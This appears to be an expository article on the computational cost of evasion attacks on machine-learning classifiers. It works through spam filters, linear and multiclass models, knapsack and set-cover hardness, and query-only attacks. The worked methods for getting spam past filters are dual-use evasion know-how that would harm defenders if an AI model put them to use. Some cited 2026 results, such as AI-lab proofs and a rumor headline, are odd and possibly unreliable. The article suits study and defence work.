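# The computational cost of evasion attacks, from linear classifiers to genetic search

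## What an evasion attack computes and how its cost is counted

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class, such as spam or legitimate, malicious or harmless, or the digit 3 or the digit 7. Evasion leaves the program and its training data unchanged, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the data before training.

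*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's history of the field, traces the research to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Interest grew after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to images fool deep neural networks.

An evasion attack can take anything from one pass over a list of weights to days of trial and error. Discussions of this computation often conflate three things that can vary independently: the time an attacker needs to find a working change, the size of that change, and the theoretical difficulty of the hardest cases. For example, a tiny change may take a week to find, and an attack may take only a second on a particular classifier even if the problem is very hard in the worst case.

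### A spam filter with five words

Suppose a filter checks whether an email contains each of five words. Each word is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the classifier uses, and the filter represents an email as a list of five zeros and ones. The filter adds a weight for every word present: +2.0 for "prize", +1.5 for "transfer", −0.8 for "colleague", −1.2 for "invoice" and −1.5 for "meeting". It then subtracts 1.0 and blocks the email if the total is above zero.

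An email with "prize" and "transfer" scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 1.0, and adding "invoice" as well lowers it to −0.2, so the email gets through. The modified email is an evading input, which much of the literature calls an adversarial example. Real spammers have long used the same trick, padding messages with words typical of legitimate mail and misspelling words typical of spam.

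Many classifiers decide by comparing a numerical score with a threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write the score as g(x) and assign the label −1 (legitimate) when g(x) is below zero and +1 (malicious) otherwise. The inputs where the score equals the threshold form the decision boundary. An attacker wants to cross it without changing the original input too much, since a spam message that no longer advertises anything is useless to the sender.

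### Three tasks of different difficulty

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, state the problem in its standard form. Given a classifier c, an original input x and a distance function d, find the x' that solves:

minimise d(x, x') subject to c(x) ≠ c(x')

Minimal-cost evasion means finding the smallest distance d at which an altered input evades the classifier, where d represents the attacker's cost of altering the input. If d counts the words added or removed, the answer for the email above is 2, because the score must fall by 2.5 and changing any one word lowers it by at most 2.0.

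Biggio, Corona and colleagues reverse the problem by fixing a maximum distance d_max and pushing the score as low as possible within it. They do this because a designer can shift the threshold slightly to stop an input that only just crosses the boundary, so a sensible attacker aims for an input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

The easiest version of the task is to find any evading input within a budget, and the search ends at the first success. Near-optimal evasion requires an evading input whose cost is within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. For example, suppose cost is the number of changes, and an attacker has an evading input with 11 changes and a proof that no input with fewer than 10 changes evades. That input is within a factor of 1.1 of the minimum, even if nobody knows the exact minimum. Finding or certifying the optimum is the hardest version, because it requires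 ruling out every input with a lower cost.

Checking that a set of changes evades a filter can take far less computation than proving that no smaller set would. Suppose a filter has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and takes 10 microseconds to score an email. Checking that a particular set of five word changes evades it takes 10 microseconds. Showing by brute force that no set of four changes would have worked means scoring about 416 trillion emails, which would take over 130 years. Some classifiers have a structure that makes this exhaustive search unnecessary, and this explains much of the difference in computation between model classes.

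Most practical attacks are not guaranteed to find an evading input, or the closest one. They change the input in small steps that lower the classifier's score, and they can stall where every small step raises the score, even though an evading input exists elsewhere. A failed attack therefore proves little about the classifier, because the search may simply have been weak. When an attack succeeds, the distance it returns is an upper bound on the true minimum.

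### Measuring the size of a change

Papers on evasion attacks mainly use four distances. The table below applies them to a three-feature input that changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The absolute differences are 0, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Distance | Computation | Value here | Changes it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features that differ | 2 | Very few features, each by any amount |
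| L1 | Sum of the absolute differences | 0.7 | Few features, with the amount also counted |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared differences | 0.5 | Small changes over more features |
| L∞ | Largest single difference | 0.4 | A small change spread evenly over all features |

L0 also has a weighted version, in which changes to some features count more than changes to others. For features that are only ever 0 or 1, as in the spam filter, Kantchelian and colleagues note that the choice of distance mostly doesn't matter. Minimising L1 or L2 is then the same as minimising L0, and L∞ is useless because it equals 1 for any change.

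Real inputs also have restrictions that no distance measure captures. A pixel value must stay between black and white, and in some files an attacker can add content but cannot safely remove it. Features may also depend on each other, so changing one changes others. These restrictions shrink the set of allowed inputs but can make the search harder, because a step that lowers the score may lead to an input that nobody can build.

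Distance and running time are loosely linked. Biggio and colleagues attacked a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in 28 × 28 pixel images. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels and moved 10 grey levels at each step, so the attack reached the limit after 500 steps. Halving the step size would have doubled the computation for the same permitted distance.

### What the attacker knows

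An attacker who knows the model's structure and parameters can mount a known-weights, or white-box, attack. If the model's score is a smooth function of the input, the attacker can compute its gradient, a list of how fast the score rises or falls as each feature changes. For a neural network, one backward pass computes the whole list.

In a query-only, or black-box, attack, the attacker can submit inputs and read the answers but cannot inspect the model. With score access, each answer is a numerical confidence, so the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time. For a 784-pixel image, this takes 784 queries plus one for the unchanged original. An attacker with the weights needs only one backward pass. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Most small changes don't alter it, so the attacker can't tell whether they have moved the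 input towards the boundary.

An attacker can also train a surrogate model, which imitates the target, and attack the surrogate instead. The training data may come from a similar source, such as another collection of spam and legitimate mail, and where possible the attacker labels it by querying the target. Once the surrogate is trained, the search runs on the attacker's own computer and needs no further queries. The result may still fail against the real target, so the attacker has to test it there. Biggio and Roli note that surrogates can help even an attacker who knows the target's learning algorithm, if optimising against the target directly would be too complex.

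They also caution against taking "black-box" too literally. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that the features are pixels, and someone attacking a malware detector has to know roughly which properties of a file it uses, since changing others would not affect its output. Query counts leave out this background knowledge, although it may determine how many queries the attack needs.

### Units of cost

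The most basic unit is the arithmetic operation. A linear classifier with n features needs about n multiplications and n additions per input. For neural networks, researchers more often count passes, where a pass is one forward evaluation of the network or one backward computation of its gradient. For query-only attacks, they usually count queries, meaning inputs submitted to the target classifier. Queries are the natural unit when someone else owns the target, because the owner may charge for each request, limit the rate or notice unusual traffic.

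Some attacks also run a validity test, which is not included in any of these units. The test checks that the changed input still does what the attacker needs, for example by running a file in a sandbox, an isolated computer set up for observation. Wall-clock time and money account for all the work, but they depend on hardware, prices and how much of the work can run in parallel. If candidates are independent, a hundred machines finish about a hundred times sooner for roughly the same bill. A gradient attack gains much less from extra machines, because each step starts where the previous one ended.

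*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, counts each forward pass and each backward pass as one query. An attack of 500 steps, with one forward and one backward pass per step, therefore uses 1,000 queries, although it evaluates only 500 inputs. The benchmark combines attacks under total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image and finds that larger budgets give tighter estimates of the minimum distance. By the same count, AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks run in sequence, uses up to 7,566 queries.

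The attacks behind these figures produce different information. AutoAttack tests whether it can find an evading input within one chosen distance, so measuring how accuracy falls as the allowed distance grows requires a separate run for each distance. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten distances per model to make the comparison. The attacks in their own combinations search for the smallest change that evades the model, so a single run gives an estimate for every distance.

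Adding passes also treats a backward pass as equal to a forward one, which is only a convention. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures attacks on language models in arithmetic operations, counting a backward pass as about two forward ones. It uses operations because the total does not depend on the graphics processor or on batching, and a fixed factor converts it to processor-hours or dollars. With that weighting, the 500-step attack takes as much computation as about 1,500 forward passes. Both counts are valid, but a reader comparing two published budgets should first check what each of them adds up.

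### A working formula

For most attacks a rough estimate of the running time is:

total time ≈ number of candidates × (model time + validity-test time) + search overhead

A candidate is a changed input that the attacker tries. Model time is the time the classifier takes to process a candidate, including any backward pass and network delay. Search overhead is the work the attacker does to choose the next candidate. The figures in the table are invented, but they show how each term can make up most of the total.

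| Attack | Candidates | Model time each | Validity test each | Search overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps on a neural network | 500 | 20 ms | none | 0.5 s | 10.5 s |
| Queries to a remote classifier | 50,000 | 100 ms | none | 10 s | about 84 min |
| Trial and error with sandbox runs | 10,000 | 5 ms | 60 s | 10 s | about 6.9 days |
| Exact solver on known weights | 1 | 1 ms | none | 10 min | about 10 min |

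A faster classifier would help the attacker in the first case but make no noticeable difference in the sandbox case, where 10,000 evaluations take 50 seconds out of nearly a week. For the remote classifier, the number of queries matters most, so a better search strategy helps more than a better computer. The exact solver runs the model on almost no inputs because it works on a mathematical description of the weights, so a query count would make it seem to need almost no computation.

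The attacker in the third row can also reduce the number of sandbox runs by running the classifier first and testing the validity of only the candidates that evade it. If 2% of the 10,000 candidates evade, 200 sandbox runs remain and the total drops from 6.9 days to under three and a half hours. This works only if the search doesn't need a validity result for every candidate. At 50 cents per machine-hour, the original 10,000 sandbox runs would cost about $83, whether one machine does them in a week or a hundred machines do them in 100 minutes.

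### Worst cases and typical cases

The formula describes one attack on one classifier. Complexity theory deals with how the time grows with the size of the problem, usually in the worst case. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where an algorithm can check a proposed solution to a "yes" instance in polynomial time, even if finding one takes longer.

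Solving a Sudoku can be painstaking, but checking a completed grid takes seconds, as Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

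The question "is there an evading input within distance k of x?" is in NP whenever the classifier and the distance can be computed in polynomial time, because checking a proposed x' takes only one classifier evaluation and one distance calculation. A "no" answer generally has no proof that is as quick to check, which is why proving that an evading input is the closest possible takes much more work than presenting one.

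A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Theorists usually prove hardness by showing how to translate every instance of a known hard problem quickly into an instance of the new one. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then solve the old one quickly as well. NP contains only yes-or-no problems, and minimal-cost evasion requires finding an input, so the correct term for model classes where it is difficult is NP-hard.

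As of December 2026, no one has proved whether P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they do at 96% on 24 November, a day after Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. If P and NP differ, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

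Such problems do not necessarily need exponential time. Many theorists used to assume that 3-SAT does, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. In October 2026, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

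Such a result may have no practical effect, because it describes what happens as problems grow without limit, and a real classifier has a fixed size. OpenAI announced its own algorithm with a subexponential running time in the same month. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a size no computer could store.

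A hardness result establishes that any fast algorithm must fail on some instances, but those instances may be nothing like the ones people meet in practice. Computational Complexity notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers that work well on the problems we care about. Kantchelian and colleagues likewise show that, for classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees, even deciding whether any input receives a positive score is NP-complete, yet they allow that the models produced by common training methods may be easy to evade. Their proof uses trees built to encode a logic puzzle, whereas a spammer faces a filter trained on ordinary mail and can use any message that gets through within the budget.

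## Linear classifiers with known weights

The five-word spam filter is a linear classifier. Such a classifier gives an input x with d features the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each feature's value times its weight and b is a constant. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines are two common ways of learning the weights from data. An attacker who knows w and b can often use a formula, without any search, to calculate the smallest change that evades the classifier.

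### Real-valued features

Suppose f(x) is positive and the attacker wants to bring it down to zero. Changing the features by δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) changes the score by w·δ, whatever x is. The attacker therefore only has to work out how far a change of a given size r can lower the score, which depends on the distance:

- Under L1, the attacker has a total movement of r to spend. Each unit spent on feature i lowers the score by at most |wᵢ|, so the best plan spends everything on the feature with the heaviest weight. The score falls by r · max|wᵢ|.
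- Under L∞, every feature may move by r, so all of them should, each in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.
- Under L2, the best change points directly against w, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The score falls by r‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Setting each fall in score equal to |f(x)| gives minimum distances of |f(x)|/max|wᵢ| for L1, |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ for L2 and |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ for L∞. These changes put the input exactly on the decision boundary, so if the classifier treats a score of zero as malicious, the attacker must change the input slightly more.

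Take w = (3, −1, 2, 0.5) and an input with f(x) = 2. The largest weight is 3, ‖w‖₂ is √14.25 ≈ 3.775 and ‖w‖₁ is 6.5. The table gives the best change for each distance and the size of that change under all three distances.

| Best change for | Change to the four features | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (−0.667, 0, 0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| L2 | (−0.421, 0.140, −0.281, −0.070) | 0.912 | 0.530 | 0.421 |
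| L∞ | (−0.308, 0.308, −0.308, −0.308) | 1.231 | 0.615 | 0.308 |

Each calculation takes one pass over the d weights. The attacker can compute the norm of w once and reuse it for every input. Finding the minimum distance for a new input then takes one evaluation of the score and one division.

The distance depends heavily on the number of features. Suppose a classifier of 784-pixel images gives every pixel a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and an image scores 2. The L∞ distance is 2/39.2, or about 0.05 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A change that small to each pixel is hard to see, but together the 784 changes can lower the score by 2. The fast gradient sign method, an attack on neural networks, treats the network as linear near the input and applies the same L∞ calculation.

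For the same image, the L1 formula puts a change of 40 on one pixel, which is impossible because a pixel can move by at most 1. With limits like this, the attacker pushes the heaviest feature to its limit, then the next heaviest, and so on. In the four-feature example, if the first feature can fall by only 0.4, it lowers the score by 1.2. The third feature removes the other 0.8 by falling 0.4, for a total L1 distance of 0.8. Sorting the weights takes O(d log d) steps. The attacker can handle limits equally fast for L2 and L∞.

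Some features may also cost more to change than others. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek use a linear cost function, in which each unit of change to feature i costs aᵢ. The attacker then needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If the first feature in the example costs 4 per unit and the others cost 1, the ratios are 0.75, 1, 2 and 0.5. The best attack lowers the third feature by 1.0 at a cost of 1, whereas lowering the first feature by 0.667 would cost 2.67.

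### Yes/no features

When each feature is 1 if an email contains a particular word and 0 if it doesn't, the attacker chooses which features to flip. Removing a word with a positive weight, or adding one with a negative weight, lowers the score by the absolute value of that weight, which is called the flip's gain.

If every flip counts equally, the attacker sorts the flips by how much each lowers the score, then makes them in order from the largest reduction until the score has fallen far enough. No other set of k flips can lower the score by more than the first k in this order, so this greedy method finds the minimum number of flips in O(d log d) time.

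This method also proves that the answer is the minimum. In the earlier example with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it would take over 130 years to show by brute force that no four changes evade the filter. An attacker who knows the weights can add up the four largest gains and check that the total is too small, which takes about a millisecond, including the sort.

### Unequal costs and the knapsack problem

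Sorting no longer works when flips have different costs. Suppose an email scores 1.0, the filter blocks anything above zero, and the spammer wants to add as few characters as possible. Three words are available:

| Word | Gain | Characters | Gain per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| draft | 0.7 | 5 | 0.140 |
| memo | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 |
| note | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 |

A greedy spammer adds "draft" first, because it has the highest gain per character, and then needs one of the other words, for a total of 9 characters. Adding "memo" and "note" instead lowers the score by exactly 1.0 and takes only 8. The greedy method can also add far more than one extra character. If the list included a 50-character disclaimer with a gain of 10, the greedy spammer would choose it first, because its gain of 0.2 per character would be the highest, and would add 50 characters when 8 are enough.

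This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with different values and weights to get the highest total value within a weight limit. It is NP-hard. Suppose every word's cost equals its gain. Lowering the score by at least G at a cost of at most G then requires finding words whose gains add up to exactly G. Deciding whether such words exist is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

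Dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems and stores the answers, still works well here. Let C(i, s) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least s using only the first i words. If word i has gain gᵢ and cost cᵢ, then:

C(i, s) = min( C(i−1, s), cᵢ + C(i−1, s−gᵢ) )

The first option leaves word i out and the second includes it. In the example, lowering the score by 1.0 with only "draft" and "memo" takes at least 9 characters, and lowering it by 0.5 takes at least 4. The second option adds the 4 characters for "note" to the 4 needed for the remaining 0.5, giving a total of 8, which is fewer than the 9 needed without "note".

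The table of stored answers has a row for each word and a column for each possible score reduction, so the attacker has to round the reductions to multiples of a fixed step. One more decimal place makes the table ten times larger but adds only one digit to each number in the input. The algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time grows with the size of the numbers rather than their length in digits. It is fast when the numbers are coarsely rounded, and it doesn't contradict the hardness result.

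If costs are small whole numbers, the attacker can index the table by cost instead and store the largest reduction achievable at each total cost. With 10,000 words and a limit of 200 characters, this takes about 2 million steps and doesn't require rounding the weights. For arbitrary costs, the attacker can round the costs and find an evasion within any factor 1 + ε of the minimum cost, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. An attacker who accepts a total cost 1% above the minimum can therefore avoid the harder problem of finding the exact minimum.

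Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe evading a linear classifier with binary features as NP-hard. When the weights are known, this holds only if some features cost more to change than others, since sorting solves the equal-cost case. They also credit Lowd and Meek with an iterative algorithm for binary features that finds an evasion at no more than twice the minimum cost.

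One of the attacker models in the same paper avoids the knapsack problem by minimising the sum of the score and the cost. When costs add up across features, the attacker can consider each feature separately and flip it if the reduction in score exceeds the cost. This takes one pass, but it can miss the lowest-cost evasion. In the three-word example, the spammer has to set a penalty per character in units of score. At 0.12, all three words are worth adding, for a total of 13 characters. At 0.13, only "draft" is worth adding, and the email would still score 0.3, so the spammer gives up and leaves it unchanged. No penalty leads the spammer to add just "memo" and "note".

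### The best response to a naive Bayes filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, computed these attacks for naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam filtering. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent given the class. The probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

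The classifier is therefore linear, with one term per feature. It blocks an email if the sum of these terms, called the log odds, exceeds a threshold set by how serious each type of mistake is. To get a blocked email through, the spammer has to close the gap between its log odds and the threshold.

The spammer in this model knows the whole filter and gains 20 units of utility for each spam message that gets through. The best response is to make the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message past the filter, if that cost is below 20, and otherwise to change nothing. Dalvi and colleagues wrote this as an integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each variable indicates whether a particular feature changes to a particular value, and a feature can take only one value.

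"Adversarial Classification" (Dalvi et al., 2004) shows that the attacker's integer linear program is NP-hard by a reduction from the knapsack problem, and solves it by dynamic programming on rounded log odds. The running time is O(W Σ|Xᵢ|), where W is the log-odds gap the attacker must close, measured in rounding steps, and |Xᵢ| is the number of values that feature i can take. A gap of 50 with rounding steps of 0.01 gives W = 5,000, so 10,000 yes/no features would need on the order of 100 million steps.

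The spammer runs a quick check before starting this search. If the best ratio of gain to cost, multiplied by the 20 units available, is smaller than the gap, no changes within the budget can succeed, so the spammer leaves the email alone.

The experiments used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. In two scenarios the spammer could only add words, with a penalty for each added word in one and each added character in the other. In the third, the spammer replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The table shows the results when the filter's penalty for blocking a legitimate email was 10 times the penalty for missing spam.

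| Scenario | Cost and limit | Spam missed, out of 481 | Average attack time per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 94 | none |
| Add words | 1 per word, up to 20 words | 481 | under 5 ms |
| Add words by length | 0.1 per character, up to 200 characters | 477 | about 500 ms |
| Swap synonyms | 1 per swap, up to 20 swaps | 408 | under 5 ms |

The two word-adding scenarios give a rare direct measurement of how unequal costs affect running time. When every word has the same cost, the spammer adds words in order, starting with the most legitimate-looking. When a word's cost depends on its length, the problem becomes NP-hard and the attack is at least 100 times slower, with the longest runs on emails whose log odds were above 50. The slower attack is still practical, since at half a second per email on a 2004 computer, the attacker could process all 481 messages in about four minutes.

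Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for these changes by checking which original emails the spammer could have altered to produce the one received. It reduced missed messages to 93, 94 and 164 in the three scenarios. This assumes that the spammer is still optimising against the old filter.

### Several classes

A multiclass linear classifier has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, and picks the class with the highest score w_k·x + b_k.

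To escape the current class y, the attacker needs only one other class k to score higher. The difference between the scores of y and k is a linear function with weights w_y − w_k, so the formulas above give the distance at which the two scores are equal. With K classes, the attacker calculates K − 1 distances and chooses the smallest, which takes O(Kd) time.

Reaching a particular class takes more work than just escaping the original one. Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, in *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*, give the example of an advertiser of pharmaceutical products who would rather have spam classified as lifestyle than as politics. The lifestyle score must then be higher than the score of every other class, and a change that raises it above the spam score may raise the sport score even more.

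Xiao and colleagues prove that the inputs assigned to each class form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Finding the nearest point in such a region is a convex optimisation problem. It is a linear program under L1 or L∞ distance and a quadratic program under L2. Standard solvers handle both in polynomial time.

They tested this on a classifier that sorts messages into 20 newsgroups using 61,188 word counts. A target region has at most 122,395 flat sides, nearly all of them upper and lower limits on individual features. They used the model's parameters to solve for the optimum directly, then compared it with the result of an attack that had only query access. They also proved that under L1 with equal costs, a minimum-cost escape from the current class requires changing only one feature, as in the two-class formula.

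### Several classifiers at once

A defender can run several linear classifiers and combine their answers. How much computation the attacker then needs depends heavily on the rule for combining them. The table covers n binary classifiers with known weights, where both n and the number of features can grow.

| The system blocks an input when | The attacker must | Real-valued features | Yes/no features, equal costs |
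|---|---|---|---|
| The average score is above zero | Lower one averaged score | One formula | One sort |
| All n filters object | Fool any one filter | n formulas | n sorts |
| Any filter objects | Fool all n filters | One convex program | NP-hard |
| More than half object | Fool at least half | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Averaging adds no difficulty, because the average of several linear functions is also linear. In the third row, each filter accepts the inputs on one side of a flat boundary, and the inputs that all of them accept form a convex region. If the features are real-valued, the attacker can use a standard solver to find the nearest point in that region.

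With yes/no features, the same rule creates a hard problem even when each filter is trivial to evade on its own. Suppose six filters each start at a score of 1 and subtract 1 for every word on a short list that appears in the email, so any one word from a filter's list is enough to evade it. "Agenda" is on the lists of filters 1, 2, 4 and 5, "meeting" is on those of 1, 2 and 3, and "invoice" is on those of 4, 5 and 6. A greedy attacker adds "agenda" first because it evades four filters, but then needs both other words to evade filters 3 and 6, even though "meeting" and "invoice" alone would have evaded all six.

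Finding the fewest words that satisfy every filter is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. An attacker facing one linear filter can rank words by how useful each one is. With several filters, a word's usefulness depends on which filters the other words have already satisfied, which a fixed ranking can't capture. If the filters' lists had no words in common, the attacker could deal with each filter separately.

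Set cover is also much harder to approximate than the knapsack problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the minimum, so even a near-optimal attack can be hard to find.

An attacker who doesn't know the weights may also be limited by the number of queries needed. Stevens and Lowd (2013), in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, proved that evading unions and intersections of linear classifiers over discrete features requires exponentially many queries in the worst case. With real-valued features, the methods in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) need only polynomially many queries if one of the two classes forms a convex region.

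With real-valued features, evasion becomes hard when the attacker can't fool every classifier and has to choose which ones to fool. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) studies a defender who picks one of n classifiers at random, with probabilities the attacker knows. The attacker looks for a change within a distance budget that makes a mistake as likely as possible. Each combination of the classifiers' answers corresponds to a convex region, so the attacker can find the smallest change that reaches each region and, among those within the budget, choose the one most likely to cause a mistake. Five two-class classifiers have at most 32 combinations, but 30 can have over a billion.

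For a fixed number of classifiers, this enumeration takes polynomial time. Perdomo and Singer prove that the general problem is NP-complete by a reduction from subset sum. In their construction, classifier i's output depends only on the sign of feature i, and the input is at the origin, so a tiny change to the input can set each classifier's output independently. The probability of a mistake is the sum of the probabilities of the fooled classifiers, so making it exactly B requires fooling a set of classifiers whose probabilities add up to B.

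However, an attacker wants the highest probability of a mistake, and in this construction a tiny increase in every feature fools all the classifiers at once. The proof therefore covers hitting an exact value but not maximizing that probability. The hardness of maximizing it follows from another known result, that choosing a linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a set of training points is NP-hard. In that problem, the trainer looks for weights that put as many of the fixed points as possible on the correct side. Exchanging the roles of weights and points gives the attacker's problem, in which the weights are fixed and the attacker looks for a change that puts the input on the wrong side of as many classifiers as possible.

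Perdomo and Singer describe the problem as hard once the number of classifiers is no longer constant, but their proof uses as many classifiers as features. With d features and only log₂ d two-class classifiers, there are d combinations of outputs, so enumeration is still fast. Enumeration is also manageable when there are few features. With two features, for example, 30 two-class linear classifiers divide the plane into at most 466 regions.

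If some change within the budget fools every classifier, the attacker can look for one by gradient descent instead of enumeration. Perdomo and Singer assign a penalty to each classifier that still answers correctly and minimize the total, which is a convex function. For a distance budget ε, the total gets within δ of zero in O(ε²/δ²) steps, but a small remaining penalty can mean that some classifiers still answer correctly by a narrow margin.

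They compared these methods on five linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s. They trained each classifier with a random 75% of the pixels blanked out, so that the five relied on different parts of the image. The attacks had an L2 budget of 1.3. The table reports the highest accuracy that any of the five classifiers achieved against the attack on each image, averaged over 100 images.

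| Attack | Best classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best attack on a single classifier | 100% |
| Attack on the average of all five | 55% |
| Best single change, found by enumeration | 30% |
| Random choice among changes, found by enumeration | 16.8% |
| Random choice among changes, found by gradient descent | 52% |

The random attacks use 30 rounds. In each round, the attacker finds the best change against the current probabilities, then gives more weight to the classifiers it failed to fool. With three classes and five classifiers, there are 243 regions per image. The smallest change that reaches a region doesn't depend on the probabilities, so an attacker can solve the 243 quadratic programs once and reuse the answers in every round.

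Gradient descent took 40 steps per round and avoided the enumeration, but its attacks were much weaker. Attacking the average needed no search but required a 62% larger change to match the best random attack.

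## Linear and convex classifiers reached only through queries

An attacker who can't see a classifier's weights has to work out from its answers which features matter. Lowd and Meek formalized this problem in 2005 for an attacker who sees only the classifier's labels. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit any other input. An evading input is worse for the attacker the farther it is from an ideal input, such as the spam message that makes the best sales pitch.

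An attack counts as efficient if the number of queries it makes is polynomial in the number of features and in the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the two starting examples. The attacker seeks only minimal-cost or near-optimal evasion, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the whole classifier.

Some classifiers rule out any efficient attack. Suppose a filter uses 50 yes/no features and accepts only two possible inputs. The attacker starts with one of them, but the other may be much closer to the message the attacker most wants to send. Each rejection rules out only the input tried, so finding the other accepted input means guessing among about 10¹⁵ combinations. Attackers can learn the rules of other classifiers quickly. If a filter blocks only emails that contain every word on a secret list, a spammer can take a blocked email and remove one word at a time, putting each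 back before trying the next. The words whose removal gets the email through are the ones on the list.

### Real-valued features

Linear classifiers with real-valued features are also easy to probe. Lowd and Meek's attack begins by finding one feature with a non-zero weight. The attacker starts from a blocked input and changes its features one by one to match an accepted input. The classifier's answer has to flip at some point, and the feature changed at that step must have a non-zero weight. Lowd and Meek call the inputs just before and after the flip a sign witness, because they show whether the weight is positive or negative. With D features, this step takes at most D queries.

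The attacker then uses binary search on that feature to bring the input almost exactly to the decision boundary, and moves the feature one more unit into the accepted side. This lowers the score by an unknown amount, which the attacker uses as the unit of measurement. For every other feature, the attacker looks for the change that brings the input back to the boundary, which is smaller for features with larger weights.

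With the weights (3, −1, 2, 0.5) from the earlier example, an attacker who lowers the first feature by one unit from the boundary can restore the score by raising the third feature by 1.5, so the third weight must be two thirds of the first. Lowering the second feature by 3 instead would also restore the score, so its weight is minus one third of the first. Raising the fourth by 6 would do the same, so its weight is one sixth of the first. The attacker never learns that the first weight is 3, but the ratios are enough to choose the best feature to change.

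Each of these measurements is a line search. The attacker doubles the change until the answer flips, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. If even a very large change has no effect, the attacker treats the weight as zero. The feature costs determine how large that change has to be, since a feature with a tiny weight is worth using only if its cost is far lower than the others'.

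Finally, the attacker picks the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost and runs one more line search from the ideal input. The resulting input's cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, and each extra digit of precision adds a few queries per feature. If a line search takes ten queries, attacking a classifier of 784-pixel images takes about 8,000 queries, compared with 785 for an attacker with score access.

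### Yes/no features

Line searches don't work on yes/no features, because a feature is either present in an email or absent, with no values in between to search. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a particular feature ever affects the classifier's answer is NP-complete.

Suppose a filter blocks an email when the weights of its words add up to more than 19. Four words have weights of 5, 8, 11 and 14, and a fifth has a weight of 0.5. The fifth word changes the filter's decision only if the others in the email add up to exactly 19, as 5 and 14 do. With a threshold of 20, no combination of the four gives the right total, so the fifth word never matters. Deciding whether a word can ever change the decision therefore means solving the subset sum problem, which is hard even when the weights are known. Someone who knew the weights could answer all the queries without the filter, so a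 fast query attack that settled the question would also be a fast algorithm for subset sum.

A spammer can evade the filter without settling it. Lowd and Meek's second algorithm assumes that every change costs the same, and starts from the accepted email. It treats each difference between that email and the ideal spam message as a change, and reduces the number of changes in two ways:

- It undoes any change that the email can do without.
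- It replaces any two changes with a single new one, if the email still gets through.

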